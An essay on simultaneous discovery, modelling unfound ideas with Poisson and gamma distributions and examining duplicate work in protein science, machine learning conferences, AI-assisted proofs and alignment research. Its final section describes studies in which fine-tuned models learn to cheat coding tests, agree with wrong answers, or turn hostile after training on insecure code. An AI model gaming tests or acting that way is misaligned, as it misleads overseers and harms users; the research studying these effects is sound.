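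Whitty describes an opposite case from mathematics, the 1998 proof of a 1977 conjecture about colouring networks. Two groups had proposed the conjecture independently, but the proof depended on a large and difficult body of theory that only a small, well-coordinated group of people used. Whitty thinks there was hardly any chance that somebody else would prove it in the same year.

The estimates of a few percent are the most credible, because they come from records or surveys that could have revealed a duplicate. They show that simultaneous completion is uncommon for an ordinary project, even in a competitive field, but they are much weaker evidence of how often two people start on the same idea.

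### Duplicates that disappear

Suppose that 20 of every 100 projects begin with a rival team working on the same problem. Half of the rivals hear about the other team and choose another problem. Three-quarters of the rest have not finished when the first paper appears, so they stop. A researcher who counted finished duplicates would find 2.5 per 100 projects, one-eighth of the number that had a rival at the start. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the protein records.

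Some duplicates disappear because the losing team changes its project rather than abandoning it. In the protein data, teams that learned of a rival's structure before depositing their own took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to deposit than teams that learned of it afterwards. The teams that learned earlier included more structures in their papers, and the papers' titles were less likely to contain the word "structure" and more likely to contain "function", "mechanism" or "analysis". These teams were also more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar structure, which the winner had just provided.

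This is good for science, since the second paper adds to the first. But a historian comparing the two papers would probably not recognise them as a multiple. Hill and Stein could identify them only because the database records when each team collected its data. Most fields have no such record, so a paper that began as a duplicate looks like an original contribution on a related question.

Avoidance is harder to measure, because a scientist who never starts a project leaves no record of it. The best clue comes from a change in American patent law. From 2000, the patent office published most applications 18 months after filing. Previously, it had kept them secret until it granted a patent, which could take years. Clancy describes a study by Lück and coauthors that compared applications from just before and just after the change. Earlier publication led to 5 to 15 percent fewer applications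 that conflicted with one already pending.

Some inventors evidently change course when they can see what others have done, so counts of duplicates miss them. But inventors still filed at least 85 percent of the conflicting applications, which suggests that avoidance prevents only a modest share of duplicate inventions. Scientists may be better than inventors at avoiding duplicate work, since they meet at conferences and read each other's papers, while patents are so hard to search that people often miss the relevant one.

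## From counted multiples to ideas not yet found

The duplicates in the last section are all ideas that somebody found. To estimate how many ideas remain unfound, we need a model of how people find them, and the simplest model treats discovery as luck. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to 1,000 people each reaching into a tree with 1,000 apples and grabbing one at random, without seeing what the others are doing.

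Each person has a 0.999 probability of missing a given apple. The probability that all 1,000 people miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 0.368, so roughly 368 apples stay on the tree. Another 368 or so go to exactly one person each, and two or more people grab each of the remaining 264.

Of the 632 picked apples, 42 percent are multiples. A historian who looked only at picked apples might conclude that somebody was bound to pick each one, even though more than a third of the crop is still on the tree.

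The model also suggests that great scientists may take part in so many multiples simply because they make many discoveries. Merton used this pattern to support his definition of genius. In the model, about 63 percent of the pickers share their apple with somebody else, so someone who picked ten apples could expect to share about six, even if there was nothing special about the apples or the picker.

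### The Poisson formula

If many people each have a small chance of finding an idea, and none of them affects the others, the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

P(k) is the share of ideas with exactly k finders, μ is the average number of finders per idea, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. In Price's tree, μ is 1. Setting k to zero gives e^(−μ), the share of ideas that nobody finds.

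Each additional picker helps less than the one before. With 2,000 pickers, μ would be 2 and they would find 865 apples instead of 632. Another 1,000 pickers would find only about 85 more. Merton wanted to know how to calculate the best amount of redundancy, the point after which extra investigators hardly improve the chance of a solution. The formula gives part of the answer, but the calculation also requires the value of an apple and the cost of a picker.

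*Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Simonton's summaries of his own publications, describes several tests of the chance model. In a 1978 paper, he found that the Poisson formula predicted almost all the variation in how many multiples had two finders, three finders and so on, in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that luck matters so much that the great-genius theory is no more tenable than the theory that society determines discoveries. A year later he compared chance, genius and the spirit of the age as explanations for 579 multiples involving 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained them best, followed by the spirit of the age.

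Simonton uses the term *nullton* for a potential discovery that nobody makes, and estimates that more than a third of potential discoveries are nulltons, much as on Price's tree. Nobody can count nulltons, and lists of multiples also leave out singletons, so the estimate comes from fitting a curve to discoveries with two or more finders and extending it back to one and zero. It depends on the assumption that the curve keeps the same form there.

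### Does one finder discourage the next?

On Price's tree everyone picks at the same instant, but real scientists hear about each other's discoveries and stop looking. Brannigan and Wanner made communication central to their 1983 challenge to the chance model. According to Simonton, they argued that a *negative contagious Poisson* model explains the lists better. "Contagious" means that one discovery changes the chance of another, and "negative" means that the chance falls.

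Contagion affects the variance in the number of finders per discovery. In a simple Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Negative contagion makes the variance smaller, because it stops large groups of finders from forming, and positive contagion makes it larger. Brannigan and Wanner had argued for negative contagion. Simonton replied in 1986 that the mean and variance were nearly equal, so the models with and without contagion made almost the same predictions. He also estimated that contagion was slightly positive in his own data, in Merton's, and in Ogburn and Thomas's.

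This is compatible with the communication theory, though Simonton took it as evidence against it. If some ideas are much easier to find than others, many people will find the easy ones and few or none will find the hard ones, which raises the variance in the number of finders per idea. Communication lowers that variance, so a small net increase could result from two large effects that nearly cancel out.

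Nobody can tell from the counts alone whether one discovery encouraged the next or whether some ideas were simply easier to find. The standard model of positive contagion produces exactly the same distribution of finders per idea as a suitable mixture of easy and hard ideas.

### A test on Merton's list

We can test the Poisson formula without knowing how many ideas had one finder or none. Dividing P(k) by P(k − 1) gives μ/k, so the quantity

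k × P(k) / P(k − 1)

should equal μ for every k. According to the breakdown usually quoted for Merton and Barber's 264 multiples, 179 were doublets, with two finders each, 51 were triplets, 17 were quadruplets and 6 were quintuplets. That leaves 11 with six or more finders. The results are:

- 3 × 51 / 179 = 0.85
- 4 × 17 / 51 = 1.33
- 5 × 6 / 17 = 1.76

The figure doubles when it should stay constant. The last value is unreliable because it depends on only six quintuplets. The 11 largest cases are harder to dismiss, since a Poisson model with a μ of 1 predicts fewer than one case that large.

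We would expect this pattern if ideas differ in how easy they are to find. An idea with four finders is probably an easy one, so it is more likely to have a fifth than the formula predicts.

To see how much this matters for the ideas nobody has found, we can suppose that μ varies among ideas according to a *gamma distribution*, a standard way to describe positive quantities that can be very unequal. Its shape parameter, a, controls the inequality. When a is small, most ideas have a μ close to zero and a few have a large one. The table compares Merton's list with the simple Poisson model and a gamma model in which a is 0.5 and the average μ is 0.3. The figures for both models are new calculations, scaled so that each model produces 264 multiples.

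| Finders | Merton's list | All ideas equally easy | Ideas differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 368 | 3,410 |
| 1 | Unknown | 368 | 639 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 180 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 56 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 | 3 |

Both models come close to the actual numbers of doublets and triplets, which make up 87 percent of the list. This probably explains why Simonton found such a good fit. A model can badly underestimate the number of very large multiples and still account for most of the variation.

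The two models differ far more in the share of ideas with no finder, which is 37 percent in the first model and 79 percent in the second. Other gamma models fit about as well as the one in the table. With a shape of 1, the share is about 70 percent, and with a shape of 0.1, it is about 95 percent. Merton's list is therefore compatible with almost any large number of unfound ideas.

Simonton met the same difficulty in another paper from 1986. He ran six simulations that all started with the same chance mechanism, then added complications such as communication between scientists and differences in the probability of success. The simulations produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of nulltons, so his estimate of more than a third depends on which model he chose.

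One objection to the test is that historians are more likely to hear about a discovery with six claimants than about one with two. Simonton suspected that the lists greatly undercount multiples, especially those with few finders. If so, the figure in the test would rise with k even if all ideas were equally easy to find.

Li and colleagues provide a partial answer. They found a long tail of discoveries with many finders in Merton's list, in Simonton's later list of 1,434 multiples, and in 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank. The protein records are the most useful because a structure appears in them whether or not any historian has heard of it. Since the tail appears in all three sources, the case against the simple Poisson model doesn't depend on the exact breakdown of Merton's list.

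Li and colleagues interpret the long tail as evidence that multiple discoveries are not independent. Some may not be, but people working in complete isolation would also produce a long tail if a few ideas were much easier to find than the rest.

### From duplicates to waiting times

The apple model doesn't include time, so we can't use it to estimate how long an unfound idea is likely to stay unfound. For that we need the discovery rate λ, which we can estimate from how often rivals publish during the disclosure window.

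Suppose that other people publish a given idea at a constant rate λ. The chance that none of them does so during a window of w years is e^(−λw). If a share s of discoveries do have a rival who publishes within the window, then 1 − s = e^(−λw), and therefore

λ = −ln(1 − s) / w

The chance that the idea is still unpublished after t years is e^(−λt). This is the continuous version of the earlier formula, (1 − λ)^t, and the two are nearly equal when λ is small.

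For example, if the chance of being scooped, s, is 2.9 percent, as in the protein data, and we assume a window of one year, then λ is about 0.029. About 56 percent of ideas would still be unpublished after twenty years. If s were 10 percent, 12 percent would still be unpublished, which is the share Clancy gives for important ideas.

Clancy makes the same kind of estimate. He calculates that if ideas have a 2 to 3 percent chance of being scooped each year, 54 to 67 percent would remain unpublished after twenty years. If that is the risk over a two-year project instead, the range rises to 74 to 82 percent. He thinks it plausible that most papers or patents, if they vanished from history, would not be reproduced by anyone else within two decades.

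The length of the window makes an enormous difference. One year is too long for the protein figure, which covers only the two to six months between deposit and publication. The following estimates all use the same 2.9 percent:

| Assumed window | λ | Still unpublished after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.18 | 3% |
| 4 months | 0.09 | 17% |
| 6 months | 0.06 | 31% |
| 1 year | 0.03 | 56% |
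| 2 years | 0.015 | 75% |

Clancy suggests that his estimate of λ is probably too high, because research often takes longer than a year. This is a fair point about Hagstrom's survey, which asked about whole projects, but for the protein data the estimate is too low.

The protein records also allow an estimate over a longer window. Teams had a 7 or 8 percent chance of being scooped in the roughly two and a quarter years between collecting their X-ray data and publishing. That makes λ about 0.035 per year. At that rate, half of all ideas would still be unpublished after twenty years.

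The two windows should give similar estimates if λ were constant and the records complete, but the longer window probably misses more of the teams that gave up. For a typical protein project, then, a λ between 0.035 and 0.09 seems reasonable, which would leave between a sixth and a half of ideas unpublished after twenty years. In less competitive fields, the share could be much larger.

Soviet mathematics offers a rough check. Clancy notes that, taken literally, a rate of 2 or 3 percent implies that Americans would not have known most Soviet ideas if the two sides had been completely isolated. That is hard to reconcile with how little the total output of mathematics changed afterwards. He suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain, or that Americans may have been more likely to discover those ideas themselves. If the second explanation is right, a single λ for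 all ideas is misleading.

### The ideas left behind

When ideas differ in difficulty, people tend to find the easy ones first. The remaining ideas are harder on average, even though no individual idea has become harder.

The gamma distribution gives a simple formula for this. Suppose that when a set of ideas first comes within reach, the number of ideas with each value of λ is proportional to

λ^(a − 1) e^(−bλ)

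Here a is the shape, as before, and b sets the scale, so that the average λ is a/b. After T years, a fraction e^(−λT) of the ideas with each value of λ remains unfound. Multiplying the two expressions gives

λ^(a − 1) e^(−(b + T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + T in place of b. The average λ of the remaining ideas is therefore a/(b + T).

If a = 0.5 and b = 5, for example, the average λ of the ideas still unfound is 0.10 at the start, 0.05 after five years, and 0.02 after twenty. The share of ideas still unfound after T years is (b/(b + T))^a, which is 45 percent after twenty years. If every idea had a λ of 0.10, that share would be only 14 percent.

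The difference grows over time. In the gamma model, an idea that has gone unfound for twenty years has about a 75 percent chance of staying unfound for another twenty. With a constant λ of 0.10, the chance would still be 14 percent, because we would learn nothing about the idea from the first twenty years.

This is a problem for every estimate based on duplicates, because easy ideas are overrepresented among those already found. At any moment, an idea with a λ of 0.2 is ten times as likely to be the next discovery as one with a λ of 0.02.

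To find the average λ of the ideas people are discovering at time T, we multiply the distribution of remaining ideas by λ once more. This raises the shape from a to a + 1, so the average becomes (a + 1)/(b + T). Comparing the two averages gives

average λ of ideas just found / average λ of ideas still unfound = (a + 1) / a

When a is 0.5, this ratio is 3. In the illustration, the ideas people find in year twenty have an average λ of 0.06, while those they have not yet found average 0.02.

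Suppose we measured a λ of 0.09 for newly solved proteins, as the four-month window implies. If a were 0.5, the average λ for the ideas not yet found would be about 0.03, and about 68 percent of them would remain unfound for another twenty years. If ideas were more alike, with a equal to 2, that share would be 40 percent. Applying the measured λ directly to the unfound ideas would give 17 percent.

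The size of the correction is uncertain because nobody has measured the shape parameter a for a current research field. A value of 0.5 fits Merton's list well, but so do other values, and a list of celebrated discoveries from several centuries is a poor guide to one field today. The direction is much more certain, because rates measured from discoveries will be too high for the ideas that remain unless every idea is equally easy to find.

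Some of the ideas not yet found may still be very valuable, because the model concerns only how easy an idea is to find. If important ideas attract more searchers, as Clancy argues, the remaining ones will tend to look less important than those already found. But an idea can also remain unfound because it requires an unusual combination of skills, or because people misjudged its importance.

### When λ jumps

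The gamma model still assumes that each idea's λ stays the same over time. Clancy doubts this and notes that the assumption could be wrong in either direction. A missed discovery may become easier to see as researchers fill in the knowledge around it, or people may become less likely to make it if the field moves on to other questions.

A new tool can raise λ suddenly. Suppose an idea has a λ of 0.01 for thirty years because a measurement it needs is nearly impossible. The chance that nobody finds it in that time is 74 percent. Then somebody builds an instrument that makes the measurement routine, and λ rises to 1. The chance that the idea stays unfound for another three years is only 5 percent.

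The instrument also makes a multiple much more likely. If the first finder takes six months to publish, the chance that someone else publishes during that time is 39 percent at the new rate and 0.5 percent at the old one. A multiple, such as the rediscovery of Mendel's laws, is therefore evidence mainly about λ around the time of the discovery. A historian who applied the new rate to the previous thirty years would conclude that the idea could not have gone unfound for so long.

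A tool that helps with many ideas at once makes old evidence about all of them less useful. In the gamma illustration, the average λ of the remaining ideas is 0.02 after twenty years. If a tool makes each one ten times easier to find, the average rises to 0.2, and researchers will find about a quarter of them in the next two years instead of the next twenty. A new theorem can have the same effect, as the work on gaps between prime numbers suggests.

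The years an idea has gone unfound are therefore informative only if people could have found it during that time. If an idea depends on an instrument that appeared last year, T is one year, even if the question is a century old. With the same a and b as before, its average λ would be about 0.08, four times the average for an idea that had been within reach for twenty years.

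## Simultaneous discovery in machine learning

*Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?*, a short LessWrong note by wassname, describes the impression that somebody else in machine learning is always about to publish the same idea. wassname compares researchers to a hungry crowd in an orchard who all go for the nearest fruit, and advises pursuing less obvious ideas because somebody else will soon get to the obvious ones. To check the impression, wassname plotted Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries over time. The number rose with population but showed no distinct periods, and wassname called the result inconclusive.

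Growth in the number of papers could by itself make simultaneous discovery seem more common. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang 2026) counts 489 submissions to the 2017 meeting of ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, and 11,663 to the 2025 meeting. That is about 24 times as many papers and about 570 times as many pairs of papers. A reader would therefore notice far more matching papers in 2025 even if any two papers were no more likely to match than before. Each author's chance of having a match would also have risen about 24-fold, unless the number of ideas worth trying had grown too.

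### Two well-documented pairs

In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data like the data it was trained on. Less than a month later, Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind in London posted a paper on nearly the same model. Both teams had to deal with a random choice in the middle of the network. The usual way of training a network is to work out how a small change in each setting would change the output, which doesn't work through a random draw. Both teams rewrote the random number z as

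z = μ + σε

The network computes μ and σ, while ε is noise that doesn't depend on the network. Training can then adjust μ and σ in the usual way.

Kingma and Welling's "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes" and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra's "Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models" both introduced the variational autoencoder, trained with what is now called the reparameterization trick. Kingma and Welling later added to their paper that the other team had worked independently. The two teams also gave the method different names, which would be odd if one had copied the other. Simulation researchers had used versions of the trick for decades, however, so that part of the work was a rediscovery.

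The trick works for quantities that vary smoothly, but not for a choice between separate options, such as words. In November 2016, two teams posted the same solution a day apart. Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh called it the Concrete distribution, while Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole called it Gumbel-softmax. Instead of picking one option, the network gives each option i a weight

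y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ)

Here π_i is the probability of option i, g_i is random noise of a particular kind, and τ is a setting called the temperature. As τ approaches zero, almost all the weight goes to a single option, which is option i with probability π_i. At higher temperatures the weights change smoothly, so training works.

Jang, Gu and Poole credited the other team with an independent discovery, and nobody could have copied the work in a day. But the close dates are weak evidence that the teams had the idea at the same time. Both submitted to ICLR, whose deadline fell that week, so one could have had the idea months before the other. The pair fits Clancy's view well, because once the variational autoencoder worked, anyone who used it could see the value of extending it to discrete variables.

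### Counting twins at one conference

Huang looked for such pairs systematically among 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, using the method that Kim and colleagues had applied to physics. The method gives each paper a future vector, which reflects the work that builds on it. Huang first selected pairs from the same year whose future vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, then narrowed them down:

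| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and very similar future vectors | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three ICLR papers cite each one | 334 |
| Both papers belong to an identified topic | 162 |
| Both papers belong to the same topic | 4 |

The citation requirement removes almost all the pairs. Huang had a good reason for it, since a paper with very few citations has an unreliable future vector. Among all the pairs, one of the two most similar matched a paper on representing networks with one on least-squares regression. But the requirement also removes any twin with few citations. Only citations from other ICLR submissions count, and just 12,831 of the papers had even one.

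The data also leave out any paper that made the same discovery but appeared at another venue. Kingma and Welling published the variational autoencoder at ICLR and the DeepMind team published it at another conference, so this method would have missed that simultaneous discovery even if the data had gone back to 2014.

The topic requirement removes half of the remaining pairs because the software that grouped papers by their titles and abstracts assigned no topic to a third of all papers. In 158 of the 162 pairs left, the two papers have different topics, so they are unlikely to report the same discovery.

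Huang then checked the 162 candidate pairs against two conditions: neither paper could cite the other, and at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one had to cite both. Of these pairs, 115 passed. Only four of the 162 share a topic, so at least 111 of the pairs that passed are about different topics, which makes passing the check poor evidence of a duplicate.

Huang reports one confirmed pair of papers on the same topic among the 80 most similar pairs. One paper is about the lengths that determine whether a robot can fit objects together, and the other is a benchmark for safe handling by robot hands. Judging by their titles, the papers make different contributions, so the study may not have found any simultaneous discoveries.

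The rule that paired papers cannot cite each other also excludes some of the best cases. The Concrete and Gumbel-softmax papers are both in Huang's data, but one cites the other, so the rule would exclude them. Kim and colleagues instead relied on acknowledgments, such as a note by Hirokazu Miyake and coauthors that they had recently become aware of similar work. Huang's original pool contains 562 pairs with a direct citation, but nobody has checked how many are acknowledged twins and how many are ordinary follow-ups.

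Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics, and reports that only 975 pairs, or 0.20 percent of the original pool of pairs, pass the citation check. The share of papers involved could be much higher, depending on how much the pairs overlap. The 975 pairs could contain as few as 45 of the 22,302 papers that had future vectors (0.2 percent) if they all came from one tight cluster, or as many as 1,950 (about 9 percent) if no paper appeared in more than one pair.

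The comparison with physics is also uneven. Huang's 162 candidate pairs contain at most 324 papers, less than 1 percent of the submissions, while the physics candidates made up 11 percent of the papers studied. But Kim and colleagues started with papers that had at least five citations, didn't apply Huang's later filters, and didn't estimate an overall rate for physics either. Machine learning may have fewer twins than physics, but this study can't establish that.

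### Preprints and concurrent work

Huang suggests that simultaneous discoveries are rare because machine learning researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. A researcher who sees a rival's preprint can cite it and build on it, so what would have been two discoveries becomes one discovery and a follow-up.

Faster publication could make simultaneous discovery much less common. If an idea has a discovery rate λ of 0.1 per year, the chance that somebody else publishes it during a two-year disclosure window is about 18 percent. With a two-month window, the chance is under 2 percent. If Huang's tenfold difference were real, it could therefore come entirely from faster publication.

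However, few teams go from starting on an idea to posting a preprint in two months. With a window of six months, the chance is about 5 percent. Preprints also can't easily explain a difference from recent physics, because arXiv, the server that machine learning researchers mostly use, began in 1991 as a service for physicists. A fairer test would compare physics before and after 1991.

Huang also suggests that many papers look alike because researchers are trying to improve on the same benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. Two teams that both beat last year's best method may have done so in different ways, which would help explain why the field feels so crowded even if true duplicates are uncommon.

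Conferences have rules for papers that overlap in time. For its 2023 meeting, ICLR told reviewers that authors didn't have to compare their work with papers published in the four months before the deadline, and that reviewers could excuse them for not knowing about papers available only as preprints. NeurIPS has used a two-month limit. These rules let the slower team publish too, so the published record includes some simultaneous discoveries that would be missing in a field where editors reject the second paper. But they also make it easier for authors to leave out a rival's work, which hides simultaneous discoveries from anyone who looks for papers that acknowledge each other.

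### Papers that disappear

A search of published work misses much of what people have tried. According to Huang, 71.2 percent of 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue.

That figure is probably too high. Huang matched 27,843 submissions to records in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers. ICLR accepted 11,213 papers, so at least 16,630 of the matches must be rejected papers. That leaves at most a third of the rejected papers without a record. Some of these records may be copies of the original submission, which would explain part of the conflict. Authors also change their titles, which makes later versions harder to match, and many papers rejected in 2025 hadn't had much time to reappear.

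Even if only a third disappeared, that would be about 8,300 papers from one conference. ICLR keeps rejected submissions on a public website, so a careful researcher can still find them, but most papers rejected from other conferences become public only if their authors post them. Projects that fail before anyone writes them up leave even less trace. A search that finds no work on an idea is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

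Huang found that rejected papers disrupted later research about as much as accepted ones, so rejection doesn't prove that an idea was bad. But the comparison covers only rejected papers that left enough of a citation record to measure. The disruption scores are also unstable. Retraining the vectors behind them with the same settings but a different way of generating the data produced an almost unrelated ranking.

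### Asking the same models for ideas

Researchers increasingly ask language models for ideas, and two people who ask the same model may get the same answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that scoring ideas one at a time can't reveal this duplication. A thousand ideas may each look new compared with the literature and still be variations on a few templates.

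Using several models instead of one only modestly increases the variety of hypotheses they generate. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave models the text of a paper and asked for hypotheses that would extend it. For one set of papers, ten hypotheses from a single model were equivalent to about 2.9 distinct ones, compared with 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten different models.

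AI-generated ideas may be only slightly less varied than those of human researchers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas within a research area were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers from the same area, with mathematics the only exception among 12 fields. Newer models may also produce more varied ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that models without step-by-step reasoning produced very similar hypotheses, while reasoning models differed from one another and from humans. But every model was even less likely than human scientists to propose that two things are unrelated, so such hypotheses may go unexplored however many people ask models for ideas.

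Duplicates can be a serious problem even when average similarity differs only slightly. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a model suggested one research direction to each of 24 researchers. The suggestions fell into 22 distinct groups, so at least two of the 276 possible pairs matched. If the same rate held among 1,000 similar researchers, each would share a direction with about seven others. A sample of 24 is far too small for a reliable estimate, but it illustrates how quickly matches accumulate in a large field.

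*AutoScientists* (2026) had AI agents run experiments as well as suggest ideas. In one test, six agents tried to improve the training of a language model without seeing each other's work. Within their first two experiments, five of them found the same first improvement, which was to halve the amount of data processed at each step. The group used about a third of its budget on duplicates. The agents that made further progress then took separate paths, and their versions couldn't be combined. We would expect this pattern if a few ideas are much easier to find than the rest, and it suggests that duplication among AI systems may be worst for the most obvious next step.

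### Two teams and one model

In July 2026, two teams solved the same open problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart. The problem was to find an efficient form of unclonable encryption, which prevents a thief from splitting an encrypted message into two parts that two people could both read once they had the key. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Seyoon Ragavan of MIT and Amit Sahai of UCLA had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. Ragavan worked alone, and Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth. Both teams used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

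In *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, Ragavan (2026) calls Ananth and Sahai's construction and proof "essentially identical" to his own, apart from the proof of one lemma. The teams used the model differently. Ragavan checked its progress every two hours and redirected it, and it found a complete proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai used a system designed to help models propose and criticise solutions. The merged paper, *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), describes the two teams' conversations with the model as concurrent and independent.

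Neither team got the result from the other, so this is an unusually exact multiple. But it is weaker evidence of a thorough search than a match between two people working without the model would be. Suppose ten teams attack a problem and each has a 50 percent chance of solving it. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail is about one in a thousand. If they all rely on one model that either can or can't solve the problem, that probability is 50 percent. Shared models could therefore produce more multiples while leaving more ideas undiscovered.

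They also sharply raise λ for problems that have already been stated. Ragavan had tried this one without success a couple of years earlier. Ananth told Hall that when somebody mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". Nobody can try GPT on a problem that hasn't been posed.

More papers on unclonable encryption followed within weeks, and it is hard to say which were independent. Ananth and colleagues describe a paper by Pierre Botteron, Sébastien Designolle and Omar Fawzi as concurrent and independent work. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) says their paper generalises Ananth and Sahai's proof. Both descriptions could be partly right if Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi began independently and then used the published proof.

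Rumours can also compromise the independence of discoveries. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, with a version in the computer-checkable language Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working privately on such breakdowns for about a year, with help from several AI models. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they had key results on two related sets of equations by 15 August. OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Navier–Stokes problem. It had its proof four days later.

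Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to the other research. Still, the two efforts were at most partly independent. Even if OpenAI learned nothing about the method, it learned from the rumour that such problems were now within reach, which is valuable to know when deciding where to send thousands of AI agents.

A rumour can also shorten the disclosure window. Dor Minzer and two students at MIT had proved a weaker statement related to the unique games conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and were still writing up the proof. On 11 September, Minzer heard that OpenAI might have proved the conjecture itself. The three posted a 95-page draft three days later, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). OpenAI published its stronger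 result on 6 October. Hill and Stein's model predicts that researchers will rush in this way.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

The security of RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. The record for factoring published challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number.

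Whether this counts as a multiple depends on how it is described. Both men set a record and adapted existing software to run on graphics processors. But they factored different numbers, and Lu had announced his result before Weis finished. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, says that Weis's effort took ten days, so it probably began about six days after Lu's announcement. Weis may have had the idea earlier, but the dates don't show that he did.

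Accounts of Lu's method also conflict. Scientific American initially reported that he had apparently used no AI, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) credits Cognition's Devin agent. If Ivezic is right, people set both records by using AI agents to do engineering that others could have done earlier.

The two records are best treated as a sequence rather than a multiple discovery, but they still suggest that λ had jumped. The six years without a new record are weak evidence of how long a record will last once AI agents can do most of the work.

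## Simultaneous discovery in alignment research

Nobody seems to have counted how often alignment researchers duplicate one another's work, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The best-documented case is *inoculation prompting*, a way of training language models that two groups published together in October 2025.

### Asking a model to cheat

Developers often adapt a language model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on example answers. But the examples may teach bad habits. Suppose each example contains a coding problem with one visible test and a solution that just returns the value the test expects. A model trained on these examples will learn to pass tests without solving problems. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this. The developer keeps the bad solutions but adds an instruction to every problem, asking for code that works only on the visible test. After training,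 the developer drops the instruction, and the model cheats much less than it otherwise would.

Both groups gave roughly the same explanation. Training changes a model only as far as its answers differ from the examples, so if the instruction already makes the model cheat, training has little left to change. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a formula. In simplified notation, the change in a trait when the instruction is absent is

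k × (T* − T_s)

T* is how strongly the training examples show the trait, T_s is how strongly the instruction brings it out before training, and k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model cheats on 5 percent of ordinary problems, every training example shows cheating, and the instruction makes the untrained model cheat 90 percent of the time. If k is 1, training raises cheating on ordinary problems by 10 points, to 15 percent. Without the instruction, training would raise it to 100 percent.

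The formula also predicts when the technique will backfire. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness. Asking for playful answers during training kept the model from learning either trait, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic already.

Their main experiments used fairly small open models and tested whether a model could still learn the useful part of flawed data. In the coding experiment, every training example contained a solution that cheated, but with two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. In another experiment, they taught a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned the ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 2 or less. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite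 pattern. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the misleading data.

The technique also made one model less likely to agree with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and another less abusive in online arguments. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In the arithmetic experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

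Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the Qwen 2 model cheat before training, so the formula predicts no effect, but they worked anyway.

The other group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, worked mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They started with answers written entirely in capitalised Spanish. A model trained on these with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but almost never answered in Spanish. The two traits did not always separate so cleanly. When the group repeated the experiment on a smaller model, it answered in capitalised English 75 percent of the time under one neutral prompt but only 35 percent under another.

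They then studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code, starts giving hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated the hostile answers, although it still wrote insecure code. This worked for three datasets, including one that contained only unusual tastes in art and music.

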